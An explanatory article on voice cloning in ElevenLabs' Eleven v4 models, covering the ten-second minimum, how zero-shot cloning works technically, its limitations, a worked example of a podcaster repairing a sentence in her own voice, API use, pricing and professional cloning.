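# Voice cloning from ten seconds of audio in ElevenLabs' Eleven v4

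## Eleven v4 and what the ten-second figure means

ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, released the text-to-speech model Eleven v4 on 28 September 2026, along with a faster variant, Eleven v4 Turbo. Both models can speak in a real person's voice once a user has uploaded a recording of that person. The recording is called the reference audio, and the stored synthetic voice that ElevenLabs makes from it is called a voice clone.

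Ten seconds is the least audio that ElevenLabs' app accepts for cloning a voice. The company recommends one to two minutes for a good clone. Some reports of the v4 launch led with the ten-second figure, but it was already circulating months before v4 came out.

### The release

ElevenLabs describes its business as "AI voice infrastructure", which includes text-to-speech, speech recognition, music, sound effects and automated phone agents. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in the company, dates ElevenLabs' first voice cloning product to January 2023. Eleven v4 and v4 Turbo are closed models, so customers cannot download them. Customers send text through ElevenLabs' website or its API (the interface other companies' software uses to make requests) and get audio back. ElevenLabs also offers to run text-to-speech inside enterprise customers' own cloud accounts.

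*Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026), the launch announcement, is mostly about emotion and acting. On voice identity, it reports an "entirely new architecture" (the overall design of the neural network) and "a new method for capturing speakers' identities". Staniszewski and Dabkowski credit the new method with keeping each voice recognisable through long recordings and conversations.

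Both models support more than 90 languages, up from about 70 in the previous model, Eleven v3. A cloned voice can therefore speak languages its owner never learned. According to Staniszewski and Dabkowski, the voice takes on a native speaker's accent in the new language while still sounding like the same person, and it no longer drifts back towards its original accent partway through.

A single request to v4 can contain up to 10,000 characters, twice the v3 limit. ElevenLabs' *Models* reference page equates this to about ten minutes of speech, so a clone made from ten seconds of audio can produce about sixty times that much speech in one request. ElevenLabs promises "reliable speaker preservation" over such lengths. Elsewhere in its documentation, however, it still recommends Multilingual v2, a much older model, for the most stable long recordings, so the promise probably has limits.

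Eleven v4 Turbo is the version for live conversation. Staniszewski and Dabkowski give a median of about 150 milliseconds before speech begins, against 262 to 814 milliseconds for the competing models they tested. They also give a median of about 100 milliseconds for "inference", which ElevenLabs' *Understanding latency* defines as the time the model itself spends generating audio, excluding the network and the customer's own software. A person on the phone would wait longer than either figure, but the model's share of the delay is shorter than the usual pause between two people talking, and a clone running on Turbo can respond fast enough for a call.

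ElevenLabs lists the same 100-millisecond median for Flash v2.5, an older and cheaper model, and about 165 milliseconds for the conversational version of v3. Turbo adds expressive delivery at Flash's speed, along with the cloning abilities that ElevenLabs claims for the v4 family.

### Instant and Professional Voice Cloning

ElevenLabs has two methods of cloning. Instant Voice Cloning (IVC) uses a short recording to guide a model without changing the model itself. ElevenLabs calls the result an "educated guess" based on what the model learned from other voices in training. The clone is ready almost immediately, but it may not accurately reproduce a very unusual voice or an accent that was rare in the training data.

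Professional Voice Cloning (PVC) further trains a model on 30 minutes to about three hours of one person's speech. Training usually takes three to six hours, and ElevenLabs describes the result as "virtually indistinguishable" from the original voice. Users may clone only their own voice with PVC.

The ten-second figure applies only to IVC, which may matter more for v4 than it did for older models. ElevenLabs lists Flash v2.5, Turbo v2.5 and Multilingual v2 as the models every new PVC trains on automatically, and v4 is not on the list. (Turbo v2.5 is an earlier product, related to v4 Turbo only in name.) Users can train a PVC on other models once ElevenLabs allows it. There was a similar lag with v3. In August 2026 the video software company invideo wrote that ElevenLabs' documentation still described PVCs as less optimized on v3 than on the version 2 models. If v4 follows the same course,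 the quality of a voice on v4 depends largely, for now, on how well the model can work from a short recording.

### Minimum, advertised and recommended lengths

As of late November 2026, ElevenLabs' user guide *Instant Voice Cloning* requires each file uploaded in the app to last at least five seconds, and all the files together to last at least ten. ElevenLabs equates 10,000 characters with ten minutes of speech, so ten seconds is about 170 characters, or a sentence or two.

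That rule determines which recordings the software accepts, but a recording can meet it and still produce a poor clone. ElevenLabs nearly concedes this in the guide's next sentence, which advises anyone who wants a good clone to aim for the longer, recommended length.

The advertising is less careful. ElevenLabs' product page, *AI voice cloning from a few seconds of audio*, offers a "lifelike voice in moments using just a 10-second recording". Further down, a comparison of IVC with PVC lists the requirement for IVC as "1-5 minutes of audio". The top of that range is thirty times the advertised ten seconds and exceeds the three minutes at which ElevenLabs' guide tells users to stop. The figures would be consistent if ten seconds were enough for some clone and a few minutes were enough for one worth using, but the company does not explain them that way to its customers.

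Other companies' figures are ambiguous in the same way. Five days before v4 came out, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google's new speech models clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio, after a consent check. We can conclude that ElevenLabs needs a third as much audio only if both figures measure the same thing, such as the shortest upload allowed or the length needed for good results.

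For good results, ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes of clear speech by one person, without echo or background noise. It expects little improvement beyond two or three minutes and warns that extra audio can make the clone less stable, probably because the model imitates everything in the recording, including pace, breathing, mouth clicks and hiss. A longer recording contains more information about the speaker, but the speaker also has more time to change tone or drift away from the microphone, and ElevenLabs cautions that such variation leads to unpredictable output.

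ElevenLabs treats even this advice as loose. It says it has "no set rules" on length because some users have had excellent results from 30 seconds of audio while others did worse with ten minutes. How someone made the recording matters more than its length. These are anecdotes from a seller, and none involves a ten-second recording. The shortest recording with a good result in the guide is 30 seconds long.

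Martini, a company that resells access to models from ElevenLabs and others, describes what goes wrong with ten-second clones. In a guide for v3, it advises users to test a new clone on a sentence with sounds that the recording did not contain, such as a question, a string of numbers or an exclamation. In Martini's experience, instant clones fail on these sentences and professional clones do not. It recommends ten-second clones for drafts and short narration, and professional clones for anything long or public. Martini publishes no measurements, and its advice predates v4. Its explanation is still plausible, because a speaker can hardly ask a question, read out a phone number and raise their voice in two sentences, so the model has to draw on other people's speech for the rest.

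The minimum is how much audio someone needs to make a clone at all, and a voicemail greeting or a short video clip will often be enough. A clean minute of one person speaking steadily is harder to get, unless that person is cooperating or speaks in public.

### What changed with v4

The press presented ten-second cloning as a feature of the new model. The French site Journal du Geek put the figure in its headline, *Cette nouvelle IA n’a besoin que de 10 secondes* ("This new AI needs only 10 seconds") (Rakt, 2026). In Turkey, Webrazzi's *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026) listed it alongside support for more than 90 languages. Both articles appeared the day after the release, so the figure probably came from ElevenLabs' publicity. Ten seconds of audio is enough for v4, but it was already enough before v4 was released.

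Martini's guide to v3 described IVC from a 10-second sample in June 2026, three months before v4 launched. ElevenLabs' own website provides better evidence. Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, which was on the site by 7 September 2026, included a picture of the app's upload screen, with a caption about options to "upload or record 10 seconds of audio", but advised in the surrounding text that IVC needs about a minute. Before v4, therefore, the app already asked for less audio than the company advised.

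ElevenLabs wrote the minimum down in the autumn. On 3 September, its *What files do you accept for voice cloning?* gave the usual recommendations of one to two minutes for IVC and 30 to 180 minutes for PVC, but no minimum. By late November the same answer, now part of the IVC guide, had an added paragraph with the five-second and ten-second limits. This addition does not show that the rule itself changed in that period. It remains unconfirmed whether the ten seconds on the earlier upload screen was a limit the app enforced or only a suggestion.

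Over a longer period, the figure has come down. In June 2023, a16z told readers they could clone their own voice with ElevenLabs from a 30-second clip. By mid-2026, the figure had dropped to ten seconds, under v3 or an earlier model.

If v4 brought something new to cloning, it is more likely to be in speaker similarity, meaning how much the generated speech sounds like the person cloned. ElevenLabs' wording suggests this. The cloning section of the launch post by Staniszewski and Dabkowski is headed "More authentic, consistent voice cloning", which is a claim about the quality of clones. In its reference list of models, ElevenLabs credits v4 and v4 Turbo with "exceptional voice cloning capabilities" but makes no such claim in its summary of v3. If so, a user in October 2026 had to supply the same ten seconds of audio as a user in June but got a closer likeness.

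ElevenLabs still asks users for one to two minutes of audio, as it did when invideo summarised the documentation in August. This is weak evidence against a large improvement. If v4 could do with ten seconds what v3 did with a minute, one would expect the company to ask for less, but it does not seem to have revised the guide for v4. It still tells users there that they can clone a voice in any of the 32 languages that Flash v2.5 and Multilingual v2 support, while v4 supports more than 90. The advice on length may be just as old. A direct test would give v3 and v4 the same ten-second recording and compare each result with the speaker. The company's cloning guides contain no such comparison, so the size of any gain at ten seconds is unconfirmed.

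## How a model imitates a voice from a short recording

A text-to-speech model learns to speak from recordings of thousands of people. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions come close to the real recordings. The trained parameters hold general knowledge about speech, including how spelling maps to sound and how voices differ. To copy a new person's voice, the model only needs enough information to pick it out from the many voices it can already produce, and a short recording often contains enough.

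Researchers call this zero-shot cloning, because the model gets no training on the new speaker. They write it as a probability:

p(audio | text, reference; θ)

This is the probability of a piece of audio, given a text and the reference audio, for a model with parameters θ (theta). The text determines the words, and the reference determines the voice. Anything else has to come from θ, which the model learned from other people's speech. In ElevenLabs' IVC, θ stays the same for every customer, and the reference guides each output.

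The model draws its audio at random according to these probabilities, so the same inputs can give different readings. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran Microsoft's VALL-E twice on the sentence "I must do something about it" with the same reference recording, and only one reading stressed "must". This older model established one of the two main published designs, in which the model continues a recording in the same voice. The other first reduces the recording to a summary of the voice.

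### Turning sound into codes

Digital audio is a list of numbers. At VALL-E's 24,000 samples a second, ten seconds of sound is 240,000 numbers, each with 65,536 possible values, and predicting them one by one would be too slow to be practical. VALL-E therefore uses a neural codec called EnCodec. One half compresses audio into a much shorter series of codes, and the other half rebuilds the sound from them.

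EnCodec divides each second of audio into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024 entries. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each of the other seven corrects some of the error that remains.

Ten seconds of reference audio becomes 10 × 75 = 750 frames, and 750 × 8 = 6,000 codes. The three seconds that VALL-E needs for a clone become 225 frames and 1,800 codes. Each code is one of 1,024 entries and takes ten bits to store, so the ten-second recording shrinks to 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes, which is a sixty-fourth of its original size.

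The choice of code strongly affects how closely a clone matches the speaker. EnCodec has to rebuild the original sound, including the voices of people not in its training data, so its codes retain the speaker's voice and the sound of the room as well as the words. Codes from HuBERT, a model for understanding speech, retain the words but lose most of the speaker's voice. Wang and colleagues measured the difference with software that scores speaker similarity from -1 to 1. A system built on HuBERT codes scored 0.126 and VALL-E scored 0.580, while two real recordings of the same person averaged 0.754.

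Codecs have since come to use fewer codes for each second of audio. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a codec with only 12.5 frames a second and 16 codes a frame, for an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Ten seconds of audio becomes 125 frames, or 2,000 codes. The first code in each frame mostly carries the content of the speech, and the other 15 carry the detail of how it sounds.

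### Continuing a recording in the same voice

VALL-E predicts audio codes much as a language model predicts words. It trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. In each training step, the model received an excerpt of 10 to 20 seconds with its text and predicted each code from the ones before it.

The same person reads an audiobook excerpt from beginning to end, so the beginning is strong evidence of how the rest will sound. A model that did not use the voice at the beginning would predict the rest badly. Training therefore rewards copying the voice, even though nobody has labelled the voices or written a rule for copying them. Any stretch of codes can serve as a prompt (material that the model continues) for the codes that follow it.

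Cloning relies on the same ability, with a stranger's recording as the beginning:

1. The codec turns the reference audio into codes. Other software converts the transcript of the reference and the new text into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and joins them together.
2. The model receives these phonemes along with the first code of every frame in the reference, as if it had already generated that much of the speech. It carries on from there, one frame at a time, and produces the first code of every frame in the new sentence. This step also settles the pace and length of the sentence.
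3. A second network adds the other seven codes. It works through them in order, handling all the frames at once, and it has all eight codes of the reference to go on.
4. The codec turns the new codes into sound.

Wang and colleagues removed the prompt from the second step to test how much it contributes. The share of wrong words stayed at 5.9%, but speaker similarity dropped from 0.585 to 0.236, which shows that most of the voice had come from the prompt, while the words had come from the text. The second network needs the prompt too. In a separate test, where the first codes came from a real recording, adding the prompt raised similarity from 0.541 to 0.732.

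*VALL-E 2* (2024) kept this method and reached human parity on two standard test sets. Training sets have also grown, with Qwen3-TTS using more than five million hours of speech, over eighty times as much as VALL-E.

### Summarising a voice as a list of numbers

The other design uses a network called a speaker encoder to compress the reference into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a voice. Similar voices get similar embeddings. Software for checking a speaker's identity works the same way, and the similarity scores above are comparisons between two embeddings.

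A clear recent example is Confucius4-TTS, an open-weight model from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao, described in *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026). A network pretrained on large amounts of speech first turns the reference recording into a set of measurements for each brief slice of time. The speaker encoder then gives more weight to some slices than others and pools them all into 1,280 numbers, whether the recording lasts three seconds or thirty. The model places this list in front of the text and generates speech codes from both.

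The training method encourages the encoder to use those 1,280 numbers to describe the voice instead of irrelevant facts about the recording, such as which words the person said. Each training example uses two different recordings of the same person. The encoder summarises the first, and the model has to predict the second. Only what the two recordings share, mainly the voice, helps with the prediction. Earlier systems often used an encoder trained only to tell people apart. Confucius4-TTS trains its encoder together with the speech model, so the encoder can also keep details that matter for producing a voice.

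Pooling throws away most of the order of events in the reference recording, so the clone is less tied to the recording's rhythm and intonation. This is useful when a voice has to speak in many styles. Pooling also removes the need for a transcript of the reference. A prompt of audio codes keeps the order, so the clone follows the person's delivery more closely.

Some recent models, including Qwen3-TTS and Confucius4-TTS, let the user supply either an embedding or a recording with its transcript. Qwen3-TTS offers the embedding for speed, but Hu and colleagues say the recording preserves rhythm and intonation better. For Confucius4-TTS in English, continuing the recording raised speaker similarity from 0.700 to 0.715 and the word error rate from 1.49% to 1.68%. Both differences are small, and in Chinese similarity rose by only 0.001.

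Continuation can also fail badly. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner et al., 2026) describes a Turkish text-to-speech service that first made its instant clones by continuation. Users complained of missing words, silent gaps and loops, and in a test of 200 outputs, the clones skipped 21.9% of words. The company then stopped giving the model a transcript of the reference. The model still receives the reference as a sequence of sound, but no longer treats it as unfinished speech. This change, together with extra checks on each piece of output, reduced skipped words to 1.7%. Similarity on clean recordings stayed the same, so the clones' likeness did not depend on continuation, at least in this system.

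Many systems combine the designs. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), a model that makes video with sound receives the reference both as a sequence and as a speaker embedding. Confucius4-TTS does something similar in its second stage, which turns the speech codes into sound. That stage receives another embedding and a detailed frequency record of the reference, so the 1,280 numbers do not have to describe the whole voice.

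### Conditioning and further training at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs' customer explainer, *Voice cloning*, says that instant voice cloning (IVC) uses the recording as "a conditioning signal at inference time". This means the finished model takes the recording as an extra input, which steers the output it generates. ElevenLabs adds that IVC does not update the model's weights (its parameters).

That description fits a speaker embedding, a prompt of audio codes or a mixture of the two. The explainer mentions "the model's voice codec", which suggests that the system uses audio codes somewhere, but it discusses IVC in general, not v4 specifically. ElevenLabs does not appear to have published v4's internal design. The "new method for capturing speakers' identities" that Staniszewski and Dabkowski announced could be a better speaker encoder, a different kind of prompt or something else. VALL-E and the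 2026 models show how conditioning can work and help explain how instant clones behave, but nobody outside the company can say how closely v4 resembles them.

PVC does change θ, through further training called fine-tuning. The new parameters, θ′, bias the model towards this speaker even before it receives a reference. ElevenLabs recommends at least thirty minutes of speech, which would be 135,000 frames and 1.08 million codes in VALL-E's codec. At an ordinary speaking pace, thirty minutes is about 4,500 words, enough for a speaker's occasional habits to appear several times.

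ElevenLabs publishes no measurements of the difference between its two methods. Saygili and colleagues measured the difference in their own service, which has the same two kinds of clone. Across four speakers, similarity averaged 0.651 for instant clones and 0.770 for fine-tuned clones. They warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05. The difference here, 0.119, is more than twice that, but four speakers is a small sample.

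Their fine-tuning is also much lighter than ElevenLabs'. It leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, on one to five minutes of speech. This takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with several hours for a PVC. Many customers' adapters can share one copy of the main model. ElevenLabs does not say whether PVC uses adapters.

More audio did not always make a better fine-tuned clone. For one speaker, an adapter trained on 580 seconds of speech scored 0.68, while another trained on 78 seconds scored 0.72. Saygili and colleagues suspect that a match between recording sessions mattered more than the amount of audio. Bad recordings are also a bigger problem in fine-tuning because their flaws affect the parameters, whereas an IVC user can upload a better clip.

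ElevenLabs plans to extend fine-tuning beyond individual voices by helping businesses fine-tune its voice models on their own data "in the coming months", according to Murphy (2026) in *Building the interaction layer for AI*.

### What ten seconds of speech leaves out

Ten seconds of speech contains only about 25 words, usually all in one mood, so its six thousand codes hold limited information about a person. Many of the codes are also nearly redundant, because a single vowel can span ten or more frames that sound much alike.

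The recording is most informative about timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two people apart when they sing the same note. Timbre depends largely on the size and shape of the throat and mouth, which affect every vowel, so ten seconds of speech contains many samples of it. The recording also gives the person's usual pitch and some of their range. It reveals part of their accent, depending on the words they say. For example, "bath" or "cup" may show that a speaker is from the north of England, but only if the clip includes one of those words.

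Other traits are probably missing from the recording. English has around forty sounds, and 25 words will often omit the rarer ones, such as the middle consonant of "measure". Few people laugh in a ten-second clip, and even fewer get angry. Habits of timing are harder to capture because they only become apparent through repetition. If the speaker pauses for a second before a name, they may always talk that way, or they may have forgotten the name. Ten seconds of audio isn't enough to distinguish the two, and the model may reproduce the pause either way.

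The model fills these gaps from θ. In effect, it produces the laugh or the missing consonant that would be likely for someone with a voice like the one in the recording. ElevenLabs calls IVC an "educated guess", which is a fair description. The guess should be good for a person who resembles many speakers in the training data and poor for one who resembles few.

VALL-E's results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues asked listeners to rate similarity to the original speaker from 1 to 5. On audiobook recordings much like the training data, VALL-E scored 4.38, compared with 4.5 for genuine recordings of the same people. On a second set, with a variety of English accents, VALL-E scored 3.81 and genuine recordings scored 4.29, a gap four times as large. They blamed the shortage of accented speakers in the training data, and noted that audiobooks contain mostly one style of speech, reading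 aloud. Models trained on far more data probably have smaller gaps, but ElevenLabs' warning about rare accents suggests that the problem remains. Limebear's *Voice cloning API* names "wide emotional range" as another weakness of IVC.

A voice clone can be easier to understand than the person it copies. In April 2026, the Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* publicised a study by two researchers from University College London and the University of Roehampton. Listeners in the study understood voice clones better in background noise than they understood the original speakers. This may be because models learn from a lot of clear, careful speech and fill in some of that clarity when they copy people who mumble.

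The model cannot always use the extra information in a longer clip. Cartesia's *Clone Voices*, a guide from another voice company, calls ten seconds the "sweet spot" and says a longer recording will not give a better clone. In the Turkish service, references of a minute or more severely degraded the speech. How much information a model can use from a recording depends on its design and presumably on the lengths of the recordings it was trained on. A limit in one company's product is therefore weak evidence of the same limit in another's.

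### Why clones copy noise, echo and mood

A recording of someone speaking in a tiled kitchen captures the room's echo along with the voice. The echo is as predictable as the voice, since a room seldom changes in the middle of a clip, so a model trained to continue recordings learns to reproduce both. Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E produced echoing speech when the reference had an echo, while YourTTS, an earlier system that relied on speaker embeddings, produced clean speech from the same kind of reference. They credited the difference to the wider range of recording conditions in VALL-E's training data. The systems' designs may also have contributed, because a speaker embedding can leave out the room's acoustics while keeping the characteristics of the voice.

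An embedding can still capture the room and microphone along with the voice, so the output may not be clean. If both recordings in a training pair come from the same session, they share all three, and training does not penalize the encoder for encoding all of them. Whichever design it uses, ElevenLabs warns that noise, compression and an unusual recording environment all affect an instant clone.

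Background noise in the clip can make the model skip words as well as add a hiss. In tests by Saygili and colleagues, noise 12 decibels quieter than the speech made the model skip between 29% and 49% of the words. Cartesia advises against cleaning up the clip first unless the noise is substantial, saying that any processing makes the clone less like the source. Software that removes hiss also tends to remove some of the voice's breathiness and roughness.

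The speaker's mood carries over in much the same way. People who begin a sentence calmly usually finish it calmly, so a model trained to continue recordings learns to keep the mood steady. VALL-E preserved emotions such as anger from its reference recordings without any training on speech labelled by emotion. This tendency is a problem for a user who uploads calm narration and then asks for a shout, because the result may be a compromise between the two. ElevenLabs gives almost this example in its explainer, and Cartesia warns that a monotone recording leads to a monotone clone.

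Even if the model overcomes that pull, a calm recording contains little evidence of how this particular person shouts. Shouting makes the voice harsher as well as louder, raises its pitch and changes the vowels, and all of these changes vary from person to person. The model therefore has to base the shout on how other people shout.

The Turkish service gives a rough idea of how much style alone can change a voice. Repeated outputs in a plain style scored about 0.91 for similarity to the plain voice. When the user added a style instruction, the score fell to between 0.64 and 0.80, although the voice was supposed to be the same. Part of that drop may come from comparing lively speech with calm speech, since a real person who shouts would also score lower against their own calm recording.

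Staniszewski and Dabkowski say Eleven v4 follows written directions about emotion more accurately than earlier models. If so, a clone made from a calm recording may shout convincingly, which would solve the problem of weak delivery. That would not make the shout an accurate copy of how the speaker shouts, though a listener who has never heard the speaker angry would have nothing to compare it with.

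### Speaking a language the owner does not know

A clone can speak Korean even if the original speaker can't, because the model learned the language from Korean speakers in training and stores that knowledge in θ. The reference only has to supply the voice. Confucius4-TTS takes the speaker embedding, a short written instruction that names the language, and the text, in that order, and can do this in 14 languages. Its training data presumably includes few people who speak more than two or three of them, so the model has to treat timbre as something it can combine with any language.

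According to ElevenLabs' user guide, users can clone a voice from a recording in a language the AI does not support. The clone may capture the person's tone, but it cannot speak that language.

Continuation makes switching languages harder, because the model has to process a transcript in one language and then continue in another. Wang and colleagues at NetEase compared how well several models generated Chinese speech from Japanese recordings. CosyVoice 2, which needs a transcript, got 48.1% of characters wrong, possibly because Japanese and Chinese share many written characters. Confucius4-TTS, which doesn't use a transcript, got 4.87% wrong. But the newer CosyVoice 3 also needs a transcript, and its error rate was about 7%.

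Training on other languages also helps the model capture the voice in the reference recording. The Turkish model in *Alania-2*, trained from scratch on Turkish alone, scored only 0.41 for similarity when it cloned English recordings into Turkish. A larger model that had learned 30 languages before the same company trained it further on Turkish scored 0.64. A model trained only on Turkish may have trouble separating an English speaker's voice from the unfamiliar sounds of English.

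Accent is hard to handle because it belongs partly to the speaker and partly to the language. If the model copies an English speaker's accent faithfully, the clone will speak Spanish with an English accent, but replacing it with a native accent removes something that friends would recognise. Limebear tells developers to check whether the voice still sounds like the same person and whether the pronunciation sounds natural. ElevenLabs has chosen the native accent for v4 and says that the clone keeps the speaker's identity.

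A listening test of v4's predecessor, Eleven v3, suggests that it is hard to preserve a speaker's timbre while pronouncing another language authentically. NetEase researchers had fluent speakers rank the output of six systems without knowing which was which. For Chinese voices speaking Korean, v3 ranked best for authentic pronunciation, with an average position of 1.30, and worst for similarity of timbre, at 5.60. For Chinese voices speaking Japanese, it ranked first for pronunciation and fifth for timbre. NetEase's own model, Confucius4-TTS, ranked first for timbre and second for pronunciation in both language pairs, which suggests that a model can do both well. The exact positions deserve some caution, because NetEase was testing its own model on its own private material. The test predates v4, so whether v4 preserves timbre better is unknown.

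Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-TTS on one speaker in a single language, and the resulting voice could speak all ten languages the model supports. They report that timbre and rhythm carried over, but their figures for this test measure only word accuracy.

Cartesia recommends the simplest solution, recording the person speaking the target language. If the person does not speak that language, there is no original recording to check the clone's accent or rhythm against, and testers can compare only its timbre with the person's real voice.

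## Making and using a clone

Limebear lists repairing recorded speech among the main uses of IVC. For example, a podcaster who mistakenly said that a bridge opened in 1978 instead of 1987 can generate the corrected passage in her own voice and splice it into the episode. If she recorded the sentence again on another day, with the microphone in a slightly different place, the retake may stand out from the speech around it.

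IVC suits her because she needs one sentence and needs it today. PVC would take hours of training and a more expensive plan.

### Preparing the recording

The app accepts either an existing file or a new recording. An excerpt from her episode is probably the better choice, because the model copies the sound of the microphone and room and the speaker's mood along with the voice. The new sentence has to match the episode in all of these.

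She should use only a minute or two of the episode, since audio beyond two or three minutes adds little and can make the clone worse. She can take it from several parts of the episode, because ElevenLabs counts the total length, not the number of files. The parts should sound alike and have no long silences.

Only one person should speak in the recording. Another voice, even in the background, can make it unclear which one to clone. The speaker's tone should be steady to keep the output predictable. The recording should have no echo or background noise, since the clone could copy them. ElevenLabs suggests using noise-removal software if necessary.

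The advice about echo applies to clones meant for general use. If this episode has a slight echo, a sentence without any would sound out of place, so a reference with the same echo may work better.

ElevenLabs also recommends an average volume between -23 and -18 dB RMS, with peaks at -3 dB. Decibels here measure how far a sound is below the loudest level a digital file can hold, and RMS (root mean square) is a kind of average over time. The recommended average is about 7% to 13% of the maximum amplitude, and the peaks reach about 71%. A much louder recording distorts because the tops of the sound waves hit the limit, while a much quieter one makes the equipment's hiss loud relative to the voice. Most audio editors display both RMS and peak levels.

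The file format matters much less. ElevenLabs recommends MP3 at 192 kilobits per second or more in one part of its guide and 128 in another, and says higher rates make little difference. Uncompressed WAV files rarely improve a clone and can cause upload problems.

### From upload to finished sentence

The podcaster works in ElevenCreative, the company's browser app:

1. She chooses Instant Voice Cloning and uploads her excerpt.
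2. She names and labels the voice, confirms that she has the right and the consent to clone it (a statement that ElevenLabs takes largely on trust), and saves it.
3. She opens My Voices, clicks "Use voice" and selects Eleven v4 as the model.
4. She types the corrected sentence, generates the audio and listens.

Her sentence is "The bridge opened in 1987, two years late and well over budget." Given Martini's warning about numbers, an excerpt in which she reads out another date would help. ElevenLabs also warns that one of its older models, Flash v2.5, may read numbers oddly. It gives no such warning for v4, but typing "nineteen eighty-seven" avoids the risk.

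She can direct the delivery with tags, which are instructions placed in the text in square brackets. Staniszewski and Dabkowski give examples such as [laughs] and [said angrily in French accent], and v4 can also add sound effects from tags like [light rain]. A correction in the middle of an episode needs a plainer delivery, perhaps [calm, matter-of-fact]. The model also takes its tone from the text, so she may get a better match by including the sentences on either side and cutting them from the audio afterwards. If v4 mispronounces the name of the bridge, she can spell it in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which Staniszewski and Dabkowski say v4 handles more reliably than earlier models.

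The same text gives a somewhat different reading each time, so if the first take doesn't fit, she can generate several and keep the best. If every take has the wrong accent or tone, more takes are unlikely to help. ElevenLabs does not let users change the accent or tone of a finished clone, so she has to make a new one from different audio. Small changes in the samples can make a large difference to the clone.

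She should keep the excerpt after the episode is out. The clone stays in her ElevenLabs account and can't be downloaded, and a second clone made from the same audio will sound slightly different from the first.

### The same task through the API

A podcast-editing company might want to offer this repair inside its own software. According to Limebear, a developer creates an API key, a secret code that identifies the account, and uploads the voice samples to ElevenLabs' cloning endpoint (the address that accepts them). ElevenLabs returns a voice ID, a string of letters and digits that stands for the new clone.

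Every later request includes that ID. To correct the sentence about the bridge, the software sends the text, the voice ID and a model ID (`eleven_v4` or `eleven_v4_turbo`) and receives an audio file or stream. It does not need to upload the samples again.

ElevenLabs' documentation is inconsistent about where to send a v4 request. Its models reference directs developers to the Text to Dialogue API, which is designed for conversations between several voices, and to a streaming version for v4 Turbo. But the sample code on the documentation's front page sends `eleven_v4` to the ordinary text-to-speech service. Both routes may work, and a developer can check with one short request.

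Anyone with the key can generate speech with the account's voices. Limebear therefore advises developers to restrict what each key can do and to log the creation of every clone.

### Plans and prices

In mid-November 2026, ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* listed Eleven v4 at $0.08 per 1,000 characters and v4 Turbo at $0.04. A thousand characters is about a minute of speech, so v4 costs roughly eight cents a minute. V4 costs the same as v3 and Multilingual v2, and v4 Turbo costs the same as Flash. The sentence about the bridge has 63 characters with the date in digits, so each take in v4 costs about half a cent.

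The podcaster should expect to pay for a subscription, which is the main expense. According to ElevenLabs' *Billing*, cloning requires the Starter plan or above, and the free plan's three custom voice slots are only for voices that the user designs from a written description. *Billing* dates from June 2026, before v4. In April, an ElevenLabs advertising page, *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, described IVC as "Available on Free plan", although a table on the same page listed it under Starter and above.

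Professional voice cloning (PVC) requires the Creator plan or higher. The table lists the November prices, the voice limits from ElevenLabs' *How many voice slots do I get per tier*, and the PVC slots from ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning*.

| Plan | Price per month | v4 characters included (API) | Custom voices | PVC slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10,000 | 3, no clones | 0 |
| Starter | $6 | 75,000 | 10 | 0 |
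| Creator | $22 | 275,000 | 30 | 1 |
| Pro | $99 | 1,238,000 | 160 | 1 |
| Scale | $299 | 3,738,000 | 660 | 3 |
| Business | $990 | 12,375,000 | 660 | 10 |

Prices exclude tax. New customers paid $1 for their first month of Starter and $11 for their first month of Creator, so the podcaster could fix her episode for $1. Paid plans also give her commercial rights to the audio, which she needs if the podcast carries advertising. Free users may publish their audio only for non-commercial purposes and must credit ElevenLabs.

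The allowance in the app may be smaller than the one in the table. The voice cloning product page lists 30,000 credits a month for Starter. At one credit per character, the rate in the documentation, that would still cover more than 400 takes of her sentence.

The custom voice limit applies to how many voices a user can keep at one time. A separate monthly quota, 65 on Starter, covers adding and editing voices, so a Starter user who deletes old clones to make room can create far more than ten in a month.

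### Which clones work with v4

Instant clones work with both v4 and v4 Turbo. ElevenLabs says both models offer "high-fidelity voice cloning", and an instant clone needs no training before it can be used with them.

Whether v4 supports professional voice clones (PVCs) is less clear. *Professional Voice Cloning* still lists only older models for automatic training, and ElevenLabs does not state there that v4 can be fine-tuned on a customer's voice. Another answer on the same page lists the supported languages as "all languages available in the Eleven v4 model family", which implies that a PVC can be used with v4 in some form. That answer may be an old one with the new model's name in it, since its list includes Irish and Yoruba, which the models reference lists under v3 but not v4.

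A user who already has a PVC can hover over it under My Voices in the app to see the available models. A tick marks a model that has already been fine-tuned on the voice, and a plus sign marks one that the user can start fine-tuning with a click. If v4 has neither mark, the user may still be able to select it for that voice, but should not expect the likeness that fine-tuning gives.

### When to choose PVC

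PVC is worth the effort when the voice is central to the product. Limebear recommends it for audiobooks, game characters, advertising and dubbing, where people may listen for hours or hear the voice in many moods. It is also the better choice when an instant clone has failed to capture someone's accent or manner of speaking.

It requires much more work from the speaker. The minimum is half an hour of audio, but ElevenLabs recommends at least an hour, ideally close to three. The app provides scripts to read and can remove noise or separate speakers. For people recording at home, ElevenLabs suggests sitting about two fists from the microphone and hanging up a thick duvet to dampen the room. All the recordings should be in the style the user wants from the clone, so an audiobook narrator should read from a book, but singing does not work.

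After the upload, the speaker has to pass voice verification. Training can then take up to 24 hours if the queue is long. Users may clone only their own voice, even if another person consents to being cloned, so a publisher who wants an author's voice has to ask the author to create the clone in their own account and share it through a private link.

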